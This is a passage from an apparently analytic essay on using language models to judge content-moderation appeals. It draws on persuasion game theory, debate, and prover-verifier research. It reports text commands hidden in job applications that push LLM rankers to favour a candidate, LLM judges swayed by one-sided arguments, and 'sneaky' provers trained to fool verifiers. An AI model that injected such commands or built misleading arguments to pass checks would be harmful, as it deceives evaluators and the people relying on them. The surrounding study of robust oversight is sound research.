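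The mixed pool is more worrying for the employer. Baxi and colleagues conclude that added text can occasionally lift a less experienced candidate above a more experienced one, but with DeepSeek and the command, it did so nearly every time. The five less experienced candidates could not have started lower than eighth on average, so a rise of 6.5 places put the one with the command at an average rank of 1.5 or better. To average that, the candidate must have overtaken at least one more experienced rival in about nine rounds out of ten.

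The advantage shrank as more candidates added text. Baxi and colleagues tested every possible number of users in a pool of ten, running 30 rounds for each. Among equal candidates, the average gain under DeepSeek fell steadily towards zero, and few candidates rose at all once about eight of the ten had the text. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gain from the command declined in the same way, while praise had little effect however many candidates used it. Results were similar in a pool where everyone had ten years of experience.

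Part of this decline is arithmetic. If k of ten equal candidates add text and take the top k places, their average gain is (10 − k)/2, which is 4.5 places when one candidate adds text, 1 when eight do and 0 when all ten do. The mixed pool provides better evidence about the model, because only one experience group added text at a time. If all five less experienced candidates had overtaken the others, they would have gained about five places each. With praise, their gain fell towards zero, so DeepSeek was relying mainly on experience. The command remained more effective than praise, although its benefit also declined. Baxi and colleagues did not test a mixed pool in which everyone added text, so it is unclear whether that would restore the ranking by experience.

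A payoff table shows why candidates might add such text even though it helps nobody once everyone does. Suppose two equally good candidates, A and B, compete for an interview worth 1, and the effort and risk of adding the text reduce a candidate's payoff by 0.05. If only one adds it, that candidate's chance of getting the interview rises from 50% to 90%. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

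| | B adds nothing | B adds the text |
|---|---|---|
| A adds nothing | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.85 |
| A adds the text | 0.85, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.45 |

A and B each gain 0.35 by adding the text, whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, both add it, and each ends up 0.05 worse off than if neither had.

The experiment cannot show whether real applicants would reach this equilibrium, because the researchers decided who added text. They measured each user's gain against a pool in which nobody added any. A candidate deciding whether to add text would instead need to compare adding it with holding out when the others have already added it. The two gains can differ greatly. If nine candidates each gain 0.4 places, the tenth must lose 3.6, so the average gain can be small even when the last candidate has a strong reason to join in. But few users of the text rose when most had it, which suggests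 that those who held out did not fall far. Some candidates might then sensibly leave the text out, and the equilibrium would include both users and non-users. The ranks of the candidates who held out would show how much they lost, but Baxi and colleagues did not study effects on them. Real applicants would also have to guess how many others were using the text and whether the employer would penalise it.

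### When opponents bring out the truth

Competition can also lead rivals to say too little. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, imagine two companies whose drugs each have a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients. If both reveal how well their drugs work, each sells to 34%. But if only one company reveals this, it sells to 20% while its competitor sells to 40%, so neither reveals anything. If each company could also reveal how well the other's drug worked, there would be an equilibrium in which patients learned everything.

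The companies are opponents because each has the right to speak about the other's case. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between parties with verifiable information is enough for a good decision. They found that a sophisticated decision maker who knows what information exists and what each party wants may not need competition. The employer who assumes the worst about a worker with no certificate is an example. Competition is generally not enough for a decision maker without this knowledge or scepticism, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of a central condition, full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

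This matters for language models, which may overlook a missing link in an argument unless an opponent points it out. But the condition requires an opponent who knows the truth and can prove it. If only the author knows why they quoted an insult, an opponent can cast doubt on the author's explanation but can't provide evidence against it.

### Why an answer's force depends on what it answers

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, add an opponent to their example of five independent facts. As before, the speaker deserves to win if at least three of the facts are favourable. Both sides know all five facts, and neither can show a false one. The best rule for each format produces the following number of errors:

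| Format | Errors in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| The speaker shows two facts | 4 |
| Each side shows one fact at the same time | 5 |
| The speaker shows one fact, then the opponent shows one | 3 |
| The speaker names three facts, then the opponent may disprove one | 0 |

Each of the first three formats puts two facts before the listener, yet an opponent helps only if that opponent hears the speaker first. The best rule for taking turns says which answers defeat which opening facts:

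| Speaker opens with | Opponent wins by answering with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose the speaker opens with fact 1. Given how each side plays in equilibrium, the chance that the speaker deserves to win is only 20% if the opponent answers with fact 2, but 75% if the opponent answers with fact 3. Facts 2 and 3 are equally important, but an opponent who had fact 2 would have used it, so when the opponent answers with fact 3, the judge can infer that fact 2 favours the speaker. If the speaker opens with fact 3 instead, the opponent can't defeat it with fact 1. A judge who only counts the facts on each side would miss these inferences.

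Glazer and Rubinstein found signs that people draw similar inferences. They asked students in Tel Aviv to argue that education was improving in most of the world's capitals, after an opponent showed that it was getting worse in Bangkok. Half of 38 students answered with evidence from Manila, and no more than 21% chose any one of Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. The samples were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein did not treat the results as firmly established.

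The listener doesn't need to commit in advance to the rule that leads to three errors, because following it already means choosing the likelier answer each time. But the same game has another natural equilibrium in which the listener makes seven errors. It may also be hard to write such a rule into a policy. If a rule for speakers who take turns can only distinguish Far Eastern cities from the rest, even the best one leads to seven errors. With the same two categories, requiring a single speaker to show two facts from one category leads to only four.

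The format with no errors is easier to describe and more useful for moderation. A deserving speaker can state three true facts, but an undeserving speaker has to include a false claim, which the opponent points out. Without an opponent, even two random checks sometimes missed the false claim, but one check is enough when an opponent knows which claim it is.

### Language models judging two advocates

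Real judges weigh arguments without such tidy rules. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested language models on 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the human judges. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty models or settings then decided each case after reading arguments by two different advocates.

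Because each advocate appeared on either side at random, a judge who ignored the arguments would let each win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability by how far the results departed from this:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. Zero means that the advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means that one advocate always won. Averaged over all pairs, the more successful advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1 was generally the most persuasive and GPT-4o the least.

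Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. In a separate test, they asked each judge to decide without arguments, then gave it only GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result. The table shows some of the judges.

| Judge | Wins by the stronger advocate, most unequal pair | Decisions changed by reversing the order | Changed by a one-sided argument | Changed when also shown its first answer |
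|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano changed more decisions when the order of the parties was reversed than a coin toss would have, although it looks the most independent in the first column. It was also swayed by most one-sided arguments. Suttle and Lillis infer that it could not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, so the two sides' arguments cancelled out. Because it chose the first party 51% of the time, checking only whether it favoured one position would not have revealed the problem. An operator should reverse the order in each case and count how many decisions change.

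Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its decisions after reading a one-sided argument, but 55% when it could also see that the argument contradicted the model's earlier answer. Kim and Khashabi found a similar weakness to follow-up challenges. An opponent can prevent this deference because, with an advocate on each side, the judge has no single user to agree with.

The legal study had no correct answers, so it cannot show whether the judges were open to good arguments or susceptible to bad ones. Better advocates may have won by finding better legal points. In eight match-ups, GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 argued against itself, and one side also had a summary of the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall,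 but neither put GPT-4o last, so the judges were probably responding to something the graduates did not value.

### Debate between trained models

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training both advocates. The two models take turns making short statements, a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful, and training rewards the winner. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. A debater can challenge one step of an opponent's argument, then one part of the defence of that step, until the dispute is about something the judge can check.

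In an idealised version with perfect debaters, this process lets a judge with limited time settle far harder questions than a single adviser's written proof would. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them.

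Later experiments used language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue about a story the judge could not read. Model judges answered 76% of questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate consistently worked better than a single adviser assigned a side at random. Debate also worked better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but results were mixed when the debaters had no such text.

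Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020, after experiments with human debaters, how a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that the honest one cannot find. Khan and colleagues' debaters had both read the story, but in an appeal, a model arguing against an author has no access to the author's intentions. Debate is therefore better suited to questions about the post itself, such as whether its last line condemns the insult it quotes.

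### Who would argue against an appeal

The person who reported the post has a reason to oppose the appeal, but may know little about the author's intentions or may hold a grudge. Someone the post insulted may know the context better, but asking them to argue against the appeal could expose them to more abuse. If software flagged the post, there may be neither a reporter nor an insulted person to ask. The platform could assign an employee, which is expensive, or a language model, which is cheap but would have only the context the platform can give it.

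In the appeals example, suppose that an opponent searches for evidence against all 1,000 appeals and never produces false evidence. It exposes a share s of the 700 violations, and the platform restores every other post. Before the cost of the searches, the payoff is

300 − 700(1 − s).

If s is 80%, this is 160, so the opponent is worth using if each search costs less than 0.16, where 1 is the value of restoring a permitted post. If s is 50%, 300 permitted posts and 350 violations survive, so the platform would do better to restore nothing. The opponent must expose more than 57% of the violations to be worth using, even if its searches are free.

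An opponent is more valuable where authors already have to provide evidence. In the earlier variant, 240 honest authors and 100 violators could link to a source, and restoring all 340 posts gave a payoff of 140. An opponent who exposed 80 of the violators would raise the payoff to 220. That gain of 80 makes each of the 340 searches worth up to about 0.24. The opponent would still do little for the 60 honest authors without links, because 600 violations also lack them. The platform could restore the unexposed posts without links only if the opponent caught more than 90% of those violations.

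The order in which the parties speak also matters. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) studies people who can misreport information at a cost that grows with the size of the lie. It finds that consulting people with opposed interests publicly and one after another is the only arrangement that is efficient, resistant to collusion and minimal. For appeals, this suggests showing the author's case to the opponent before the opponent answers, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's best formats. But the result may not carry over fully, because a false explanation in an appeal often costs its author nothing.

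A language model told to oppose every appeal would also argue against the honest ones. Lu and colleagues' misleading notes often succeeded against harmless posts, although an opponent identified as an advocate might do less damage than one presented as a reviewer. A platform can reduce the risk by letting the opposing model concede and by counting only objections that point to something the judge can check. It may also need to offer authors a model to argue for them, because in the legal study the better advocate often won whichever side it was on.

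## Guarantees against the most misleading argument

Some arguments convey no private information but point to something the classifier overlooked and can check. For example, a language model may miss the one message in a 300-message thread where the author condemns a quoted insult, but it can easily read that message once the author gives its number.

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) give the example of a logical formula that only one combination of true and false values satisfies. With 50 variables there are more than a million billion combinations, and under a standard assumption no efficient method always finds the right one. But anyone who receives the right combination can confirm it by going through the formula once, and a wrong combination fails this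 check no matter who sent it or why.

In computer science, a *prover* argues for a claim and a *verifier* checks it. *Completeness* is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim argued by an honest prover. *Soundness* is the probability that it does not accept a false claim argued by a dishonest prover.

### Completeness and soundness in the appeals example

Suppose that each of the 1,000 removed posts now comes with its whole thread, and that the policy permits a quotation if the author condemns it somewhere in the thread. Unlike in the original example, the model now has the information it needs to decide every appeal. On its own, the model misses the condemnations and restores nothing. If authors can point to them, and the model has a completeness of 0.90 and a soundness of 0.95, the platform restores 270 permitted posts and 35 violations, for a payoff of 270 − 35 = 235.

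With completeness C and soundness S, the payoff is

300C − 700(1 − S).

This resembles the earlier formula 300a − 700b, except that b was the success rate of the unsound arguments authors actually made, while strict soundness covers every argument they could make. Violators may study the model for months and still succeed at most 5% of the time, so the platform does not need to know how hard lying is for them or predict an equilibrium.

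Like a and b, neither completeness nor soundness is useful alone. Even together they do not determine what share of the restored posts are permitted, because that also depends on how many of the original posts are permitted. In the example, 270 of the 305 restored posts are permitted, or 89%. If only 30 of the 1,000 posts were permitted, the same verifier would restore 27 of them and about 48 violations, and the platform would do better to ignore the appeals.

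### Repeating a check

In the classical theory, a verifier can make the chance of accepting a false claim as small as needed by repeating a randomised check. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), which tests language model agents in interactive proofs, includes a standard example. A prover claims that two networks of points and lines have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles the labels on its points, and asks which network it came from. If the structures differ, a capable prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and has less than one chance in a thousand of being right ten times in a row.

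The repetition works because the verifier makes a new secret choice each time. Running a language model on the same appeal ten times does not have this effect, because a text that misleads the model once will probably mislead it again.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend the theory to a person who checks a language model's claims and sometimes makes mistakes. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and r the lowest probability that the person executes it correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

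1 − r(1 − q).

The person multiplies these figures together as checks succeed, accepts the claim once the product is small enough, and rejects it if any check fails. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit on false acceptances holds even if the prover adapts to every earlier question.

Each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. The table shows the guarantees for the appeals example when q is 0.5, r is 0.95, and honest authors always answer adequately.

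| Checks required | Permitted posts restored, at least | Violations restored, at most | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 271 | 193 | 78 |
| 4 | 244 | 53 | 191 |
| 6 | 221 | 15 | 206 |
| 8 | 199 | 4 | 195 |
| 12 | 162 | 0.3 | 162 |

Justifying q is the hard part. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule by drawing one of J requirements at random and comparing it with the records. If the schedule has a conflict, each draw finds it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says to defend the schedule. A moderator who asks an author a probing question has no comparable minimum probability that the question will expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues allow follow-up questions, but their guarantee depends only on checks with a known chance of catching a false claim.

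### Learning to check from examples

A platform would probably train its verifier on past appeals. Balcan and colleagues show how much the necessary data depends on the guarantee. Suppose that one of N candidate verifiers is correct. To find one that errs on at most a share ε of arguments like those in the training data, with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs about

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. With a million candidates and both ε and δ at 0.05, that is about 340.

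This guarantee fails as soon as people respond to the verifier. A prover who learns that the third step of an argument was faulty can replace that step and try again until something passes. The verifier's own feedback therefore leads to new arguments that no longer resemble the training data.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, under which the verifier accepts no faulty argument on most problems. If each problem has only a few correct arguments and the learner sees all of them, the formula above still applies. If each problem has many and the learner sees one at random, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to N instead of its logarithm. The method for this case accepts an argument only if every candidate consistent with the examples would accept it. One of those candidates is the correct verifier, so the method never accepts a faulty argument. The learner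 needs the extra data to avoid rejecting too many good arguments.

Appeals resemble the harder case, because honest authors can explain themselves in many ways. A platform could make them more like the easier case by accepting only a few forms of argument, such as citing a message by number and the words in it that condemn the quotation. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) derives exact trade-offs between missing a faulty step and objecting to a sound one for several simple classes of verifier.

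### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) adapts a protocol from complexity theory into a classifier made of three programs. Merlin receives the whole input and selects a few of its features to help Arthur reach the correct class. Morgana selects features to lead Arthur to a wrong one. Arthur receives only the selected features, without knowing who chose them, and either names a class or abstains. Completeness is how often Arthur names the correct class when given Merlin's features. Soundness is how often Arthur avoids naming a wrong class when given Morgana's, whether by answering correctly or by abstaining.

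Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. Suppose they are learning to tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and every photograph includes both sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although neither patch shows whether the photograph is of a boat or an island. Morgana breaks the code by sending sky from a photograph of a boat. Arthur then learns to abstain when it receives sea or sky, and Merlin has to send part of the boat.

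Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census records, with a classifier trained to accept only men. Merlin could show Arthur one feature of each person and was penalized for showing sex. When training ignored soundness, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of feature revealed the person's sex. When training required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so under the soundness requirement the classifier could not both discriminate and conceal how it did so. However, the researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the records, since Merlin could have used them as substitutes for sex.

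### How informative the selected features must be

A selected feature is informative if other cases that contain it usually belong to the same class. The *precision* of Merlin's selection for a case is the share of all cases containing the selected features that belong to that case's class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the average precision is at least

1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s/B), where k = κ/α.

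Here ε_c and ε_s are how far completeness and soundness fall short of 1, each measured on whichever class is worse, and B is the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's. The number α compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's in cases where Morgana could use a feature that works for Merlin. The *asymmetric feature correlation*, κ, is high when a set of features is spread thinly over many cases in one class but concentrated in a few cases in the other.

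Suppose completeness is 0.90 and soundness is 0.95 for both permitted posts and violations, and B is 7/3. If the selected features carried no information about the class, the average precision would be 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58.

| κ/α | Average precision is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.15 |

When κ is 1, the selected features are guaranteed to provide at least 0.26 of the 0.88 bits of information needed to determine whether a post is permitted. When κ is 7, the guarantee is useless. An adversary half as successful as Merlin weakens the guarantee as much as doubling κ does.

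Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, illustrates κ with ten images of letters and digits:

| | Five images in the class | Five images outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Four images with one letter each | One image with all four letters |
| Digits | One image with many digits | Four images with one digit each |

Suppose that Arthur accepts any letter as proof that an image is in the class. Merlin can supply a letter for four of the five images in the class, so completeness is 80%. Morgana can find a letter in only one of the five images outside it, so soundness is also 80%. Yet each letter appears once in the class and once outside it, so its precision is only 50%. Each letter is in one of the four lettered images in the class but in the only lettered image outside it, so κ is 4. The formula guarantees a precision of only 30% for these values. With 19 letters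 and 19 digits, completeness and soundness would both reach 95%, but precision would remain 50%.

The same pattern could mislead a platform. If the letters were stock phrases, the model would decide most current appeals correctly, but for a reason that has no value in any single case. Once people began to put one phrase in each violating post, instead of all of them in a single post, soundness would collapse without any change to the model.

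Wäldchen and colleagues show that κ cannot exceed the number of features in a case. This bound is weak for a 100-word post, where κ could be as high as 100 even if Merlin may select only single words. They also prove a version of the guarantee without κ, which assumes that Morgana always finds the most misleading selection. If Arthur then fails in only a share ε of cases, the selected features determine the class in every case outside some set no larger than that share. Such a search is possible for short forms, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven fields from 14.

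### Why deception is hard to plan

A company might want Merlin and Arthur to use uninformative features, for example to hide the real basis of its hiring decisions from an auditor. To pass the audit, it would have to find features that exploit a high κ while keeping completeness and soundness high. Wäldchen proves that finding the most deceptive selection is NP-hard.

The proof starts from a known hard problem, choosing k people from a social network so that as many pairs as possible are friends. Each person becomes a case outside the class, and each friendship becomes two cases inside it. Merlin can support those two cases with a feature found nowhere else, or with an uninformative feature that also appears in the two friends' cases. Soundness limits Merlin to misleading features that together appear in at most k outside cases. Using as many of these features as possible therefore means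 finding the k people with the most friendships among them.

If a further conjecture about dense networks holds, no efficient method can even guarantee to come within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the greatest possible deception, where m is the number of available features. This factor grows slowly and, ignoring constants, is only about 5.6 for a million features. The theorem also concerns the worst case. Wäldchen notes that classification itself is NP-hard in the worst case, although machine learning often succeeds at it.

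The result protects an auditor from a company that controls both Merlin and Arthur. A platform faces a different problem, because an author who wants to mislead it needs only one argument that works on one post, and the theorem does not make such an argument hard to find.

### High soundness from saying little

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results for this design. Its provers select from concepts that another program has recognised in an image, such as a small metal sphere, rather than from pixels. The table compares the concept and pixel versions on three collections of photographs.

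| Photographs | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet-1k | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 97.9% |

The pixel version has a soundness above 96% on all three collections but often fails to recognise what a photograph shows, so soundness alone is a poor measure of its quality. The concept version is much more useful, though on ImageNet-1k it is 9 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary image classifier that gives no checkable reasons.

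Turan and colleagues leave language to future work. Concepts might suit appeals better than single words, because "the author condemns the quotation" is a more useful reason than "disgraceful". But the guarantee would then depend on the program that recognises condemnation, and a misleading post could cause that program to make a mistake before Merlin or Morgana selected anything.

### Who has to move first

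The Merlin-Arthur classifier uses separate honest and dishonest provers. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead studies a single prover that always argues for "yes", like an author who always wants their post restored, and a verifier whose objective is the correct answer. The paper examines all eight orders in which the two sides can choose their strategies and learn the case, assuming that some complete and sound way of checking exists.

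| Order | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The verifier chooses before the prover and before anyone learns the case (two versions) | Checking is always complete and sound |
| Both choose at once, then learn the case | Complete and sound checking is possible, but so is ignoring the prover |
| The prover chooses, then the verifier, then they learn the case | The prover reveals nothing |
| The verifier learns the case before choosing (four versions) | The verifier can settle that one case without learning to check |

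The result in the second row is the babbling equilibrium again. In the third row, the prover loses by revealing anything because its penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability the verifier assigns to "yes". The prover gains less when that probability rises in some cases than it loses when the probability falls in others. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also moves first but reveals some information, because the judge convicts as soon as guilt is 50% likely.

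The first row supports commitment. A platform should fix its way of checking before authors decide how to argue.

Anil and colleagues also trained small programs on a visual search. Each image was a grid of 100 red and blue squares with a hidden plus sign, and the verifier had to establish the plus sign's colour. It could examine only part of the grid, and the prover told it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the prover's messages directly. All of the verifier's "yes" answers were correct under the first attack, and 99% were correct under the second. For a verifier trained with a cooperative prover, no "yes" answers were correct under either attack.

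### The cost of making answers checkable

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large experiment with language models, which is now mainly of historical interest. The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover was told to be either helpful or sneaky. Training rewarded helpful solutions for being correct and convincing to a much smaller verifier, and sneaky ones for being wrong and convincing. Each round began by training a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds.

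Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Larger verifiers resisted better. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of three attacks until the fourth round, while one with a hundredth resisted all three after the initial round, for as long as the researchers continued them. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

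Although no human took part in the training, contractors given 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training went on. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's work, though that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The helpful prover solved about 60% of problems correctly, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. But the solutions from the model trained only for correctness eventually became almost unreadable.

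Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, split the prover into a solver and a translator. The solver is trained only to get the right answer and then kept fixed. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the same answer. A sneaky translator, with access to the right answer, writes convincing arguments for wrong ones. When the solver is wrong, training penalises the faithful translator for making the mistake look convincing. Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria in which the verifier moves first are exactly those in which translation is faithful and checking is complete and sound.

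In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and 56.9% of the answers were correct after translation. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Their version of the older method, in which one model does both jobs, answered 22.3% correctly. They acknowledge that it may also have done badly because its model could not reason before writing the proof. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current models, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check.

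A platform could divide the work in a similar way. An author could explain a post in ordinary words, one model could turn the explanation into a list of claims about numbered messages, and another model could check those claims. Authors who write badly would then lose less from a rule that accepts only checkable arguments. The experiments do not cover this use, and the first model would also have to avoid adding claims the author never made.

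### One adversary or all of them

These experiments measured soundness only against the attacks that the researchers tried. Other attacks might succeed, so measured soundness is an upper limit on true soundness. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks far from complete, and Anil and colleagues note that there may be convincing false proofs that their methods could not find.

The number of attempts an adversary gets matters as much as the adversary's skill. Suppose a platform measures a soundness of 0.95 by letting an adversary write one appeal for each violation. If authors could test 20 drafts on their own copy of the model, and each draft had an independent 5% chance of working, 64% of them would find one that works. The platform would restore about 449 violations, and its payoff would be negative even if it restored all 300 permitted posts. An evaluation should therefore give the adversary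 at least as many attempts as a determined author would have, and a model at least as good as the ones authors can use.

The verifier also has to be competent in the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which has one language model question another, warns that a model near the limit of its competence can reject good arguments and accept bad ones. Its strong results came from chemistry and physics questions on which the verifier was competent enough to keep challenging the answers. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. A model that works well in English may therefore be a poor verifier for appeals in a language it handles less well.

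### Answers that are not in the text

Anil and colleagues and Turan and colleagues assume that the input determines the correct label, as do Wäldchen and colleagues. In the original appeals example, it doesn't, and the best free claim has the same chance of success, F, for every author. Completeness is then at most F, while soundness is 1 − F, so

C + S ≤ 1.

A completeness of 0.90 would limit soundness to 0.10. Training cannot change this, because the verifier lacks a fact that no argument can prove. The platform has to obtain the fact some other way, such as by auditing records outside the submission.

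Real appeals would include both cases with a checkable answer and cases without one. Suppose that 180 of the 300 authors with permitted posts condemned the quotation in the thread, and that the other 120 meant to condemn it but didn't say so. If the verifier accepts 90% of the 180 and none of the 120, and its soundness is 0.95, the platform restores 162 permitted posts and 35 violations, for a payoff of 127. Completeness over all 300 is 0.54. A platform that measured completeness only on cases with a checkable answer would report 0.90 and leave out the 120 authors whose appeals could not succeed.

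### Terms without a settled meaning

Completeness and soundness also require a correct answer to compare with. School mathematics problems have one, but Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. Zhang and colleagues' model excludes statements that have no definite truth value.

Policies contain many such statements. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a joke condemns hatred or spreads it, and the Oversight Board was divided over the two-buttons meme. Labels can hide this disagreement. If a platform takes one group of moderators as its standard, a soundness of 0.95 means arguments rarely move the model away from that group's view. An argument that convinces the model that the group was wrong counts as a successful deception.

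The platform can replace a contested term like "condemn" with something it can check, such as whether the author criticises the quotation in the same thread. This makes the guarantee meaningful but changes the rule, because irony would no longer count as condemnation and an insincere sentence of criticism would. The platform may do better to use the verifier only to check what the thread contains and who said it, and leave the meaning of "condemn" to people whose judgement it does not claim to verify.

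### Comparison with limits on feature changes

The guarantees in strategic classification, such as the accuracy of the 0.7 threshold in the job example, apply to agents who can change their features only by a limited amount. Similarly, a classifier has *adversarial robustness* if its decision stays the same when an input changes too little for a person to notice. Wäldchen and colleagues compare this property with soundness, which means that hiding parts of an input does not make the classifier choose a wrong class.

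| | Limited feature changes | Misleading arguments |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Replace x with any x′ it can afford | Send any message m, or select any part of x |
| What the decision maker must know | The cost of each change, or which changes are possible | Which checks a false claim is likely to fail |
| What honest people lose | The expense of meeting a stricter standard | Some true claims that fail a check |
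| What undermines the guarantee | Changes that cost almost nothing | Facts that are not in x |

Soundness means that a false claim fails however the author words it, so a large number of possible messages does not weaken the guarantee. In this respect, it suits free text better than the mistake limits for online learning, which the number of messages made useless. However, a verifier needs honest people to find and present the right evidence, while the threshold of 0.7 works even when applicants never explain themselves.

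Neither guarantee implies the other. A model that ignores all arguments is perfectly sound, but authors may still fool it by respelling a slur. Morgana can only select from the existing input, so high soundness against Morgana does not protect against authors who edit their threads. A platform facing both edits and misleading arguments would need the model to reject a violation under every combination of a message and an edit the author can feasibly make.

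In the appeals example, suppose that authors can still add messages to a thread after the platform removes the post. All 700 authors of violations could then add a condemnation and point to it. The verifier would correctly confirm 90% of these claims, so the platform would restore 630 violations, for a payoff of 270 − 630 = −360. The platform can prevent this by saving each thread when it removes the post and checking claims only against the saved copy. Authors who know the rule in advance could still add an insincere condemnation when they first post, and checking the thread would not reveal that it was insincere.

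## Procedures that weaken the incentive to mislead

Even when a platform cannot check the facts behind an appeal, it can reduce what people gain by lying or by polishing their words. Four designs are meant to do this: conducting random audits with penalties, rewriting every submission, rewarding claims that the reader can check, and keeping paid advisers from influencing the judgement that sets their pay.

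### Audits and penalties

Suppose that a false claim earns its author 1 if nobody checks it, and costs the author F, for example through a suspension, if the platform checks it. When the platform checks a share a of claims, a lie is worth on average

(1 − a) − aF.

This is negative if a is above 1/(1 + F). With F = 4, the platform only has to check slightly more than 20% of claims.

In the appeals example, suppose that investigators can establish why an author repeated an insult, and that each check reduces the platform's payoff by 0.2. If the platform commits to checking just over 20% of appeals, none of the 700 authors whose posts broke the rules will appeal. The platform restores all 300 permitted posts and checks about 60 of them, for a payoff of 300 − 12 = 288. Without a penalty, those 700 authors would gain by lying unless the platform checked every appeal. Checking all 1,000 would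 reduce its payoff to 300 − 200 = 100.

The platform has to commit to these checks in advance because they find no lies, so it would have no reason to carry them out once the appeals arrived. If it instead decided whether to check after reading the appeals, it would check only when at least one claim in five was false, since each check lowers its payoff by 0.2 and each lie exposed raises it by 1. In the resulting equilibrium, 75 authors lie alongside the 300 honest ones, the platform checks 20% of the claims, and its payoff is 225.

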